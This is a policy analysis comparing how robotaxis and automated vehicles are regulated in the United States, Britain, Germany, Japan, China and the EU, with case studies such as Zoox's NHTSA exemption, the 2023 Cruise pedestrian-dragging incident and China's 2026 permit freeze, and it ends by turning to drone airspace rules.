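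*DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) compares the original bill with the revision Allen published in November. The revision limited each company to 200 cars and the whole city to 800. It let the transportation department stop a dangerous operator immediately, and it required companies to report within 12 hours any crash that caused injury, death or more than $1,000 of damage. Companies would have had to drive at least 75,000 driverless test miles in the District before applying for commercial service. To reassure workers, the bill gave ride-hailing drivers the right to bargain collectively and spent part of the fees on retraining. It also treated an application as approved if the department missed its own deadline, to prevent delay.

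*Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026) reports that the committee voted the bill down on 12 November. *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) reports that activists and council members had argued about both job losses and public safety. These need separate treatment because only the safety argument bears on whether a regulator kept out an unsafe system.

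The labour objection is easy to document. Prince Of Petworth (2026), in *JLG*, quoted a statement by Janeese Lewis George, a council member and the presumptive next mayor, which began "DC is facing a jobs crisis" and called rushing legalization irresponsible given expected job losses from AI. A council may reasonably weigh jobs, but a refusal for that reason is not evidence about the cars' safety. The safety objection is harder to assess. The bill's small fleet, testing requirement and stop power addressed many of the usual concerns, but a member who doubted the department's competence could still have voted no for safety reasons.

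The refusal delayed paid service less than it might seem. Rogers estimated that paid service would have been unlikely before 2028 even if the council had passed the bill in 2026, because the law would still have needed funding, a congressional review and two rounds of applications.

### Where federal rules were the bottleneck

Unlike Waymo, Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, was at first affected more by federal standards than by state rules. Those standards were written for cars with drivers, and Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals and can drive in either direction.

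In 2022 Zoox certified its vehicle as compliant anyway, and NHTSA opened an investigation into whether it was. Just Auto reports that the agency ended the inquiry in August 2025 by granting an exemption for demonstrations. Zoox could not have received that exemption much earlier, because until April 2025 NHTSA's regulations allowed such exemptions only for imported vehicles, a limit unrelated to safety. Companies building the same kind of vehicle in the United States had no equivalent route. From 2016 through 2025 the agency exempted more than 460 imported automated vehicles for projects in 31 states.

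NHTSA barred Zoox from charging fares under the demonstration exemption. On 22 August 2025 the company applied for a commercial exemption from parts of eight standards, which cover windshield defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impact, glazing and crash protection (NHTSA, 2026). Zoox argued that requiring compliance would keep its vehicle off the market even though it was at least as safe overall as a compliant one. NHTSA granted the exemption with effect from 31 July 2026, 343 days after the application. California's utilities commission took 198 days to decide on Waymo's expansion in 2026, but a slow federal decision holds a company back in every state.

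NHTSA acknowledged that its traditional approach had "proven inadequate" for deciding such applications in good time. It used to set one fixed list of conditions for a vehicle's whole life, which meant trying to predict what the software might do years later. It now issues a first authorization that fits the system's current abilities and amends it as they change. Under the exemption, Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops. Carrier Management (2026) quotes Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, as saying that the agency can withdraw permission if it sees major safety issues.

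Earlier applicants did worse. General Motors petitioned in 2018 to build a car without a steering wheel and in 2022 to build the Origin, a shuttle-like vehicle for its robotaxi subsidiary Cruise. It withdrew both petitions before NHTSA decided on them. NHTSA had granted one commercial exemption for an automated vehicle, a small, slow delivery vehicle with no seats, in 2020.

The law also limits the exemption to 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months. Over two years Zoox could deploy 5,000, about twice Waymo's whole fleet in November 2025, so the cap does not yet seriously constrain a robotaxi company. It would constrain a carmaker that wanted to sell cars without steering wheels to the public, because a factory line needs far larger volumes. NHTSA is rewriting the standards and expects that individual exemptions may then be unnecessary.

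Even with the exemption, Zoox could not immediately start charging for rides. It told Smart Cities Dive that it was still working with regulators in Nevada and California on the requirements for paid rides. Zoox therefore had to go through its reviews in sequence, which is the slow case in the queueing arithmetic. A national regulator with power over both stages could have run them together, but only if it had decided the federal part faster than NHTSA did.

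### Cruise, October 2023

In August 2023 California's utilities commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. Less than two months later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and officials took weeks to establish what had happened.

On the evening of 2 October a human driver hit a woman on Market Street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet beneath it.

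Cruise knew about the dragging by the next morning. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm the company later hired to investigate, reported that more than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise met officials on 3 October. Staff planned to show a video in those meetings without commentary. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in several meetings, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of its written crash report to NHTSA.

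The agencies learned what had happened at different times. California's DMV said it had seen footage that ended when the car first stopped. It learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. The utilities commission requested information on 5 October and received the full video on 19 October. On 16 October, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians.

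On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The commission suspended the permit it had issued later the same day. Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide two days later, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change their software. In 2024 it settled with NHTSA for $1.5 million. It also admitted to filing a false report and was fined $500,000 in a federal criminal case. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

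This case supports both sides of the argument about overlap. All the agencies began with the same incomplete account from Cruise, so their first judgments were not independent. But the DMV discovered the omission by comparing notes with another agency, and it could act without waiting for a federal finding. With a single regulator, only one agency would have had to accept the false report. On the other hand, the cars kept running for 22 days, which is a long time, and both California agencies had cleared Cruise for commercial service before the crash.

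### Emergency crews

San Francisco's firefighters had warned about robotaxis before the Cruise crash. By August 2023 the fire department had logged more than 50 cases that year of robotaxis interfering with its work, for example by stopping in front of engines or driving into emergency scenes. The city asked the utilities commission not to expand the service, but the commission approved the expansion anyway.

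The problem persisted as the fleets grew. During a blackout in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic signals and blocked streets. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that the blackout malfunctions, along with traffic jams on 4 July 2026, had brought the cars under public scrutiny.

On 8 July NHTSA wrote to the developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" it had found of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* reproduces the main passages. In the full letter, the agency rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the failure a functional insufficiency, a term close to the language of a safety defect. It promised to meet the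 developers by the end of the month. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* noted that the letter specified no penalties.

The national letter came nearly three years after the local warnings. One reason may be that NHTSA's reporting system covers crashes, not cases where a robotaxi delays an ambulance for four minutes without hitting anything. A firefighter who sees such a delay reports it to a city. The requirement that Zoox report inappropriate stops closes this gap, but only for one company.

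Local authorities had the information here but no power to act on it. Nothing prevented NHTSA from collecting the same reports directly from fire departments, as supporters of a single regulator can reasonably point out, but it did not act on the pattern until the pattern had spread. California responded in April 2026 with new requirements for companies' emergency plans and data reports. In July, Kevin Mullin, a California congressman, introduced a bill to make NHTSA set minimum standards for how the cars behave around emergency crews.

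### How the cars compare with human drivers

Robotaxis have a good crash record, although obstruction counts against them. The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is Kusano and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks at 56.7 million miles* (2025). They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires and its driverless mileage from the company, covering Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through January 2025. They calculated the human crash rate from police crash records and state mileage figures, restricted to similar vehicles and roads in the same areas.

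Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury. The rate of serious-injury crashes was 85% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%, which is wide because such crashes are rare. The rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections was 96% lower, with a narrower interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo was not significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types the researchers examined.

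Insurance claims give a partly independent check. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), in a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, examined claims from 25.3 million driverless miles. They found two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers, and nine property damage claims, compared with about 78. Claims reflect whether the car's owner was liable, so a car that other drivers often hit from behind looks better in this study than in a count of crashes.

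Waymo employees carried out or co-wrote both studies, and outsiders cannot check the mileage from public reports. Many minor injury crashes go unreported, so the human injury benchmark depends on an estimate of the missing ones. Comparisons of airbag deployments are less affected by underreporting and still favour Waymo. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, which makes it a fair benchmark for the driving that robotaxis replace, but a less fair one for comparing them with a careful person in a new car. The mileage in the crash study was on city streets, so it provides no evidence about freeways. California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, Potter reported.

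The results apply only to Waymo. No comparable study covers Zoox or Tesla, which have driven far fewer driverless miles. A regulator that treated "automated vehicles" as one class would credit newcomers with Waymo's record.

### The fight over preemption

Congress has tried to write a national law for automated cars since 2017. Its latest attempt, the House's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, would require a manufacturer to complete a safety case before it sells an automated car. The safety case would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk" of crashes, death or injury. The manufacturer would still certify its own work, but with more paperwork, and would give the safety case to NHTSA if asked.

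The bill would then bar states and cities from prohibiting, "in whole or in part", the manufacture, sale or introduction into interstate commerce of an automated car that has a safety case. They would keep authority over traffic laws, registration, safety inspections, insurance, congestion management, consumer protection and the environment. It is unclear whether California could still require operating permits, because such a requirement is neither plainly a ban on sale nor plainly a traffic law. Smart Cities Dive reported in January that Adam Raviv, a lawyer at Sidley, thought an earlier draft might still allow rules for vehicles already in use. On that reading, California might be able to keep its permits, but a court would have to decide.

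The effect on crash information is clearer. States could no longer require manufacturers to report the more serious crashes to them, and would draw on a federal database instead. Manufacturers would have at least 30 days to file a report. Cruise's first report could then have arrived after the DMV suspended its permits, and the utilities commission would probably have lost the power to demand the video. But the database would let researchers calculate crash rates for every company without relying on voluntary figures, because manufacturers would have to report their driverless mileage every quarter for five years.

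The bill would bar NHTSA from requiring manual controls in vehicles designed only for driverless use, like Zoox's, provided that passengers could order the vehicle to stop safely and then get out. The exemption's 2,500 cap would no longer limit such vehicles for lacking those controls.

A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had written the draft with the Republican Bob Latta, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it, though she predicted that a bipartisan law would eventually pass. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that the main objections were preemption and weak data reporting. Hillary Cain of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, argued that national standards would let American companies deploy safely and immediately while other countries move ahead. Michael Brooks of the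 Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the bill would not require manufacturers to submit safety cases routinely.

Brooks's objection seems to me the strongest because it does not depend on any view about states' rights. The bill would displace some state authority in exchange for a document that NHTSA might never read. Supporters can answer that NHTSA has never approved ordinary cars in advance either, that recalls and lawsuits discipline manufacturers, and that the bill preserves manufacturers' common-law liability. That answer is weaker because NHTSA lost staff in 2025.

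Cities and unions have other reasons to resist the federal bill. San Francisco's experience suggests that cities see failures first, and the bill would leave them dependent on federal data. Unions have found it easier to delay automation locally, as they did with the District's bill, than in Congress, so a national ceiling would take away their best venue.

Truck legislation has moved a little further with a narrower approach. On 22 May, a House committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year transport bill worth $580 billion according to the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026). The bill leaves out the SELF DRIVE Act but would require a safety case showing that automated trucks are at least as safe as trucks with human drivers, which is a clearer test than "unreasonable risk". It would also require a human aboard school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous loads, and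 would treat the manufacturer as the driver when courts decide liability.

Its preemption is much weaker. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains that the Transportation Department can already set aside a state truck safety rule that is stricter than the federal one if the rule has no safety benefit, conflicts with federal regulation or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. The bill would confirm that this power covers automated trucks. The department has to decide case by case, and it has seldom set a rule aside. When it set aside California's rest-break rules for truckers in 2018, a federal court upheld the decision by deferring to the agency's reading of the law, but courts no longer defer in that way.

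The U.S. Department of Transportation does not plan to change how federal and state regulators divide power. Its strategy of 3 September 2026, *America Leads* (2026), sets priorities to 2030 and creates no binding rules. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the strategy keeps vehicle safety with NHTSA and licensing, registration and traffic law with the states. It also reports that the strategy describes the relationship as "increasingly complementary", since a robotaxi's traffic violation in one state can be evidence of a defect that NHTSA can address with a nationwide recall. Keeping this division fits poorly with NHTSA's call five weeks earlier for a single national standard. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to help write that standard. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a safety coalition, warned that the consortium's work should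 not replace binding federal rules.

Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026. Ogozalek (2026), in *Graves*, reported in July that the House would not vote on the transport bill before its August recess. The law it was meant to replace expired on 30 September. After the November elections, Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, expected Congress to take up a long-term bill again in 2027, with the likely Democratic leader on the committee wanting to start from the same text. Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, reported that this Democrat had discouraged calls for a better bill. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

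## Automated vehicles under national laws: Britain, Germany, Japan, China and the European Union

While Congress debated a national law for automated cars, Germany, Japan and Britain each passed one, the European Union adopted common rules for approving the vehicles, and China's central ministries let selected cities write their own rules. Most robotaxis were still running in the United States and China in August, according to Tageblatt's *Uber und Partnerfirma bekommen Robotaxi-Lizenz in London* (2026). This suggests that legal uncertainty is not the main thing holding robotaxis back, since the countries that legislated early would otherwise be expected to have the most.

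All five systems separate the decision about the vehicle from the decision about where it may run.

| Place | Who approves the vehicle | Who permits the area or service | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Vehicle Certification Agency | Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, with local consent for taxi-like services | At least as safe as a careful and competent human driver |
| Germany | Federal Motor Transport Authority | An authority in each state | A list of technical abilities |
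| Japan | Transport ministry | Prefectural public safety commission | No injuries from foreseeable and preventable accidents |
| China | Ministries set the framework; cities admit cars to trials | City governments | Local tests and trial mileage |
| European Union | One member state's authority, for the whole bloc | Each member state | No unreasonable risk |

### Britain: a law that is mostly not yet in force

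The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 followed a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. Under the full scheme, a car must pass ordinary type approval and then a separate authorisation, in which the transport secretary decides whether it can drive itself safely and legally. Each authorised car will have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the developer or manufacturer, that is responsible for how it drives. If the car travels with nobody in the driver's seat, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey. One company may hold both roles. Separating the roles should let a regulator punish an operator for bad maintenance without reopening the approval of the software.

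The Act's section on the *Statement of safety principles* (2024) requires automated cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make Britain's roads safer overall. The government's consultation on the details, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes setting the standard for the cars at that minimum. When an earlier government asked the public about it, 56% agreed and 39% did not. Some critics thought it too low for a machine that never gets tired or drunk. The government replied that nobody had defined a higher standard or shown how to measure one. It added that a draft United Nations regulation uses the same benchmark, so a stricter British test would impose extra requirements on developers and delay them. The wish to match an international text is turning Parliament's minimum into something close to a maximum.

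A careful and competent driver is better than the average one, but the Waymo crash figures cited in the consultation compare its cars with average drivers. The draft therefore relies on behaviour instead of crash rates. It groups good driving under five headings: vehicle control, hazard perception, obeying traffic rules, interaction with other road users, and adapting to conditions. The two national agencies have already adapted the framework that examiners use to test human drivers. The government assumes that cars which behave this way will, as a fleet, be as safe as careful drivers. That is plausible for ordinary driving, but an examiner's test may reveal little about how cars handle rare situations, like the closed freeway section that Waymo's cars mishandled in California.

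The government intends to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, more than three years after it became law. In June 2025 it decided to start the passenger permits early. A company that wants to run a driverless pilot in the meantime needs three permissions, which the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) sets out:

1. A vehicle special order, which exempts the car from rules it cannot meet, such as the one against leaving a vehicle unattended.
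2. A listing under a 2018 Act as a vehicle that can safely drive itself. The insurer is then liable for accidents the car causes in that mode.
3. A permit for the passenger service.

The applicant must also submit a safety case, which officials judge partly against the draft UN regulation. After launch, the operator must notify officials of a reportable incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 30 days. The department does not expect a car without a driver's seat or manual controls to pass current vehicle approval, so a vehicle like Zoox's would have to wait. The first permits will last about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026), though the law allows up to five years.

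Local consent is also required. Under the guidance in *Automated passenger service permits*, a licensing authority has no duty to judge whether the car drives safely, because the national agencies do that. But the Act does not limit the reasons for an authority's decision, and local politicians want safety to be among them. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) urged Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, to weigh road danger before consenting. The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's streets. If TfL takes this advice, it will review the same question as the national agencies, with fewer engineers.

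The six-week limit on consent also saves less time than it appears to, because the authority can only answer yes or no to a formal request. Any bargaining over the service has to happen beforehand, with no deadline. An applicant has no specific right of appeal against a refusal. By October 2026 TfL had not published its criteria or said when it would.

The British government had promised robotaxis in London by spring 2026. On 3 September, Uber and the British developer Wayve launched a service of 12 cars, each with a licensed driver, according to *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026). They used the ordinary minicab licence, which requires a driver. The approval route for driverless services had been open since 15 May, but no operator had completed its first stage in London, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa,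 2026).

Officials and companies disagree about the cause. Anonymous sources had told the *Financial Times* that TfL was to blame for refusing to produce guidelines. Kersley's reporting pointed to infighting at TfL, city politics and the limits of the technology. Outsiders could not tell an unfinished system from a slow permit office, since nobody would have a permit in either case. The London committee proposes moving the power to issue permits from the national government to TfL. This would remove one approval for a service that stays in London, but a company planning to operate in ten cities would have to deal with ten permit offices.

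Britain's system is also only partly centralized. The Scottish and Welsh governments issue permits for taxi-like services in their own territories, so Britain has three permitting authorities even though it is a unitary state.

### Germany: one vehicle approval in a federal state

A German law that took effect in July 2021 divides authority over automated vehicles between the federal government and the country's 16 states. The US Congress is still debating how to make that division in the United States. In Germany, the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approves the vehicle. An authority in each state then approves the area where it will run, after consulting the municipalities concerned. Hamburg, for example, can decide that certain streets are unsuitable, but it cannot reassess whether the car's sensors are good enough.

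The KBA checks that the car can handle all driving in its approved area, obey traffic law, avoid accidents, and bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches its limits. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life priority and must not choose between people by age, sex or other personal traits. The law also requires "technical supervision" by a qualified person who can switch the system off remotely or clear a manoeuvre it proposes, but who does not have to watch the car all the time. The test includes no comparison with human drivers, so compliance is easier to check than under the British standard, but this leaves open how many crashes are acceptable.

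The German arrangement is roughly what American supporters of a national standard say they want, but its federal role is stronger, because NHTSA does not approve automated driving systems in advance. It also avoids much of the duplication in the British consent procedure, since the two levels of government decide different questions. In the economic model where two reviewers must both agree, the German states add few rejections of the car itself, though they can still reject a route.

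Early use of the law was modest. In November 2022 the KBA approved a Mercedes-Benz and Bosch system that parks cars with no one inside, for one garage at Stuttgart airport. Passenger projects have kept safety drivers aboard. The Chinese developer Momenta was testing robotaxis in Munich by July 2026, according to *Momenta Robotaxi Secures Shenzhen Road Testing Permit* (2026), an Internet Info Agency report of the company's own announcement. In October, when Germany's law was more than five years old, the London committee noted that no fully autonomous passenger service had yet launched anywhere in Europe. The committee must have meant services on the scale of a robotaxi network, since a few European shuttles had already covered short fixed routes without staff aboard.

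Germany's law may have been clear but too demanding. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix on a written self-certification, whereas a German operator first needs the KBA's approval of the whole system. Or perhaps no company had a system ready to submit. German records don't cover developers that never applied, so they cannot settle which explanation is right.

### Japan: a fast first service and few others

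Japan is a unitary state, but it divides responsibility in nearly the same way as Germany. The transport ministry approves the vehicle. Under amendments passed in 2022 and effective from 1 April 2023, the public safety commission of each prefecture, which supervises the local police, permits the driverless operation. It must first consult the ministry and the mayor of each municipality on the route. The ministry's safety guidelines aim for automated cars to cause no injury or death in accidents that were reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A regulator applying that test asks whether a competent system could have avoided each accident, whereas a crash rate can look good even when some of the crashes were avoidable.

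The first service began in the town of Eiheiji in May 2023, less than two months after the rules took effect. Small electric carts, each seating a handful of people, run for about two kilometres along a former railway line at up to 12 km/h, and one person monitors several of them remotely. The project had carried passengers since 2021 under an earlier, more limited approval. The law was the last obstacle here, since the operator already had a working service and was waiting for permission to run it without a human driver.

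In October 2023 one of the carts hit a parked bicycle at low speed. Nobody was hurt, but the operator stopped the service for nearly five months, until March 2024. A closure that long would probably do more harm to a city-wide network than to a single two-kilometre route.

Growth since then has been slow. The government set a target of about 50 places with driverless services by the fiscal year 2025, but had approved fewer than a dozen early that year, mostly buses and shuttles on fixed routes. These services help a country short of bus drivers, but they are not a robotaxi industry. The prefectures do not seem to be the main reason for the slow growth, since a short route in one town involves a single commission and the holdout problem hardly arises.

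### China: cities experiment and the centre chooses

China is also a unitary state, so its central government could have created one national licence at the start, but it let cities go first. Beijing issued rules for road tests in late 2017, and Shanghai followed on 1 March 2018. According to the Shanghai government's *Timeline of city's development of robotaxi industry* (2025), the city's first test plates covered 5.6 kilometres of road. Licences for demonstrations with passengers or goods came in 2019, demonstration taxi operations in 2023, and driverless rides in designated areas in July 2024, more than six years after the first plates.

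Wuhan moved faster than China's national legislature, whose traffic law still assumed a human driver when the city's driverless taxi service began. In August 2022 Baidu, the search company behind the Apollo Go robotaxi service, received permits to charge for rides with no human driver aboard in Wuhan and Chongqing. Shenzhen's local law, the country's first on automated vehicles, took effect the same month, and Beijing's followed in April 2025. National ministries had issued trial rules from 2018 on, but these left cities to choose the roads and approve the companies.

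The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann gave the standard account of this method, which he called "experimentation under hierarchy", in articles published in 2008. Central leaders announce a broad aim and leave the means open. Local officials then try a policy, often with the quiet backing of a senior patron. If central leaders like the result, they declare the place a model, send other officials to study it and extend the policy "from point to surface", or from a few sites to the whole country. National legislation comes last, sometimes many years later. Heilmann distinguished three tools, all of which robotaxi policy has used: provisional regulations, pilot sites for one policy, and special zones with wide discretion.

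China's local pilots are less exposed to free-riding than Brandeis's laboratories, because a mayor who runs a successful pilot can hope for promotion. That prospect partly offsets the incentive to wait and copy what works in neighbouring cities. Beijing can also try a policy in one city first, which the central government in Strumpf's model cannot.

The rewards distort the results, however. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Shaoda Wang and David Yang (2021) studied 633 policy experiments that central ministries had launched since 1980. More than 80% took place in localities richer than a representative sample. Ambitious local officials also spent extra money on pilots, which the rest of the country could not match later, and the central government did not fully correct for either problem when it judged the results. If robotaxis follow the same pattern, a good record in Shenzhen, with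 its wide new roads and large budget, is weak evidence of how they would perform in a poorer inland city. Their study covered all kinds of policy, and nobody seems to have done the same analysis for automated cars.

China's central government kept the power to halt expansion nationwide, and used it in 2026. On 31 March, more than 100 Apollo Go cars stalled on the streets of Wuhan, stranding passengers. Local police thought a system fault was the likely cause. Three national agencies called in officials from the cities with robotaxis, told them to review their own safety monitoring, and stopped new permits across the country. According to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), companies could not add cars, start new tests or enter new cities.

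Existing services mostly carried on. Baidu had to stop in Wuhan, but its rival Pony AI said it was operating normally in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. The review ended in late June and some cities resumed issuing permits in July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). The permits covered only tests at first, and each city had to complete its own safety assessment before issuing any, as Tessier (2026) explained in *Robotaxis en Chine*. By October, Guangzhou had approved citywide demonstration rides for the carmaker XPENG, Monika (2026) reported in *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou*.

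The speed of this response is the best argument for a central stop power in any of the five systems. The ministries acted in every city within about a month of a fault in Wuhan, while NHTSA's letter about emergency scenes came nearly three years after San Francisco's firefighters complained. But companies that had done nothing wrong lost around three months of expansion. Whether that was excessive depends on whether their cars shared the weakness. Investigators had not published a cause when the freeze began, so pausing everyone was defensible then, but it became harder to defend each week without an explanation. Companies also could not look up what would end the freeze. Bloomberg's account relies on unnamed sources, and the ministries did not reply to its questions.

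China's earlier national freeze on approvals, from late 2024 until early 2025, had little to do with road safety. It followed protests in 2024 by Wuhan residents who said Apollo Go would take taxi drivers' jobs. Labour politics also worked against robotaxis in Washington, but the decision there applied to one city rather than the whole country.

Local and national policy don't always move together. Shenzhen passed the first major revision of its law on 25 May 2026, during the freeze, and opened the way to driverless taxis throughout the city from 1 July, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026). The central government has meanwhile begun to license some vehicles itself. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved two ordinary car models that can drive themselves in limited conditions but need a person ready to take over. They can do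 so only on designated roads in Chongqing and Beijing. National approval has started with these more limited systems, and cities still control robotaxis.

### The European Union and the negotiations in Geneva

In the European Union, a manufacturer applies to one member state's authority for type approval, which then counts in all 27 countries. Regulation 2022/1426, which took effect in September 2022, extended this process to automated driving systems in vehicles that need no driver. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that run between fixed hubs, and automated parking.

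The main limit is on numbers, because driverless cars are approved under the EU's small-series rules, which allow 1,500 passenger cars of one type a year. This cap covers driverless cars even if they have steering wheels, unlike the American cap, which applies only to exempted vehicles. No European operator is close to the EU cap yet. The European Commission promised in 2025 to widen the rules, starting with parking.

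The cap interferes with the safety test. The regulation sets an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death per 300 million miles, a little over a quarter of the American rate for human drivers. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive about 900 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it met the target. A first year's batch of 1,500 cars, each driving 40,000 miles a year, would take 15 years to cover that distance. Manufacturers therefore have to use simulation, test tracks and injury data to argue that their cars meet the target, as the regulation permits. Europe's small-series limit reduces the harm from a mistaken approval, but it also slows the collection of evidence that would justify lifting the limit.

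Type approval does not by itself permit a vehicle to drive on any country's roads. Each country keeps control of its traffic law and decides whether and where a driverless vehicle may operate. A vehicle approved in the Netherlands could be sold in Germany but would still need a German state to approve its operating area. In a country whose traffic law requires a human driver, it could not operate driverless without a change in that law or a special permit. The EU has centralized vehicle approval, the step with the highest fixed costs, so makers do not have to repeat it in all 27 member states. A robotaxi company still has to build its service city by city.

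Negotiators in Geneva have been trying to do the same across continents, through a UN forum on vehicle rules that includes Japan, China and the United States, although it belongs to the UN's economic commission for Europe. The forum runs two treaties. Countries in the first, including Japan, Britain and the EU's members, accept one another's type approvals for each regulation they apply. The second, which the United States and China have joined, produces shared technical rules but does not require members to accept one another's approvals, because a country where manufacturers certify their own cars has no approvals to exchange.

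The draft regulation on automated driving systems requires a safety case, a safety management system, checks on the manufacturer's test methods, and reporting after launch. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. In June 2026 the British government expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if the forum adopted it. It will probably affect deployment more for carmakers that want to sell one model in forty countries than for a taxi company, since no treaty obliges TfL or a Japanese prefecture to approve a taxi service.

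### Did early law bring early service?

| Place | Main legal step | First driverless public service | Service in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Act of 2024; pilot permits from May 2026 | None | A small London service with drivers aboard |
| Germany | Law in force July 2021 | None for robotaxis | Tests with safety drivers |
| Japan | Rules in force April 2023 | Eiheiji, May 2023 | Buses and shuttles on short routes |
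| China | City test rules from 2017; local laws from 2022 | Wuhan and Chongqing, 2022 | Probably over 1,000 cars in more than a dozen cities |
| European Union | Type approval from September 2022 | No robotaxi service | Tests and short shuttle routes |

The Chinese total is an estimate. Bloomberg put Apollo Go's fleet in the hundreds in April 2026, and Pony AI reported nearly 1,000 robotaxis in November 2025, some of them abroad.

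Germany, Britain and the EU had national or EU-wide law well before any large service, and none has followed. In the United States, driverless rides opened to the public in 2020 with no federal rule on how the cars should drive. China sits between the two, because companies had written permission from the start, but it was local, temporary and easy to change. So the places with the most robotaxis are those that let companies begin under partial rules. In Japan, the lack of a law was a real obstacle for an operator that was ready, but removing it didn't produce more operators over the next three years.

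The leading developers are American and Chinese and started at home, which explains slower deployment elsewhere more simply than comprehensive law does. Japan is good evidence for this. Honda planned a driverless taxi service in Tokyo for 2026 with General Motors and Cruise, using Cruise's vehicle, under rules that were already in place. Japanese regulators had not refused anything, but the plan ended when General Motors stopped funding Cruise in December 2024.

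The explanation has two weaknesses. First, Abu Dhabi has no major developer of its own, yet the Chinese company WeRide and Uber began fully driverless commercial rides there in November 2025, ahead of every large European city, so a willing government can evidently import the service. Britain has a domestic developer, Wayve, but the company's cars still carry drivers. Second, the law may affect where companies are located. Developers set up where they can test, and governments with developers nearby receive more requests for pilot schemes, so American and Chinese companies may owe part of their lead to permissive local rules a decade ago.

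Following one company across several countries would give better evidence than comparing countries, because the technology stays roughly constant. That evidence is only now becoming available in Europe. Gasgoo's *Chinese Robotaxis Expand Overseas, Face Scrutiny from European Passengers* (2026) reported on the Chinese developers' arrival in November. If a company that already runs without drivers in China or the Gulf obtains approval from the KBA and a German state's area approval within a year of applying, then the German law was workable and lacked only applicants. If the company is still testing with safety drivers in Munich in 2029, the approval process will be much harder to defend.

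## Drones: one regulator with exclusive authority over the airspace

Most countries that regulate automated cars have one body approve the vehicle and another decide where it may run, but drone law rarely divides authority this way. In the United States, the FAA alone decides whether a drone may fly, who may fly it and through which airspace. Yet more than fourteen years after Congress told the agency to integrate drones into the national airspace, it had no general rule for flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS). Rwanda also has a single aviation authority, and by late 2016 drones there were carrying blood to hospitals far beyond their operators' sight.

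### Why airspace has one regulator

An airliner can cross several states in an hour, and it shares altitudes, radio frequencies and air traffic controllers with other aircraft on its route. If Kansas required pilots who met head-on to turn right and Missouri required them to turn left, two pilots could both obey the law and still collide at the border. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, where controllers were not keeping traffic apart, and all 128 people aboard died. Two years later Congress centralized control by creating the FAA.

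This reasoning is weaker for a drone that delivers lunch across one suburb at 200 feet. Its noise and camera affect only the people below, so under the economic test of spillovers, the city would make much of the decision. But the drone may meet a medical helicopter from the next state, and the helicopter's pilot needs to know what the drone will do.

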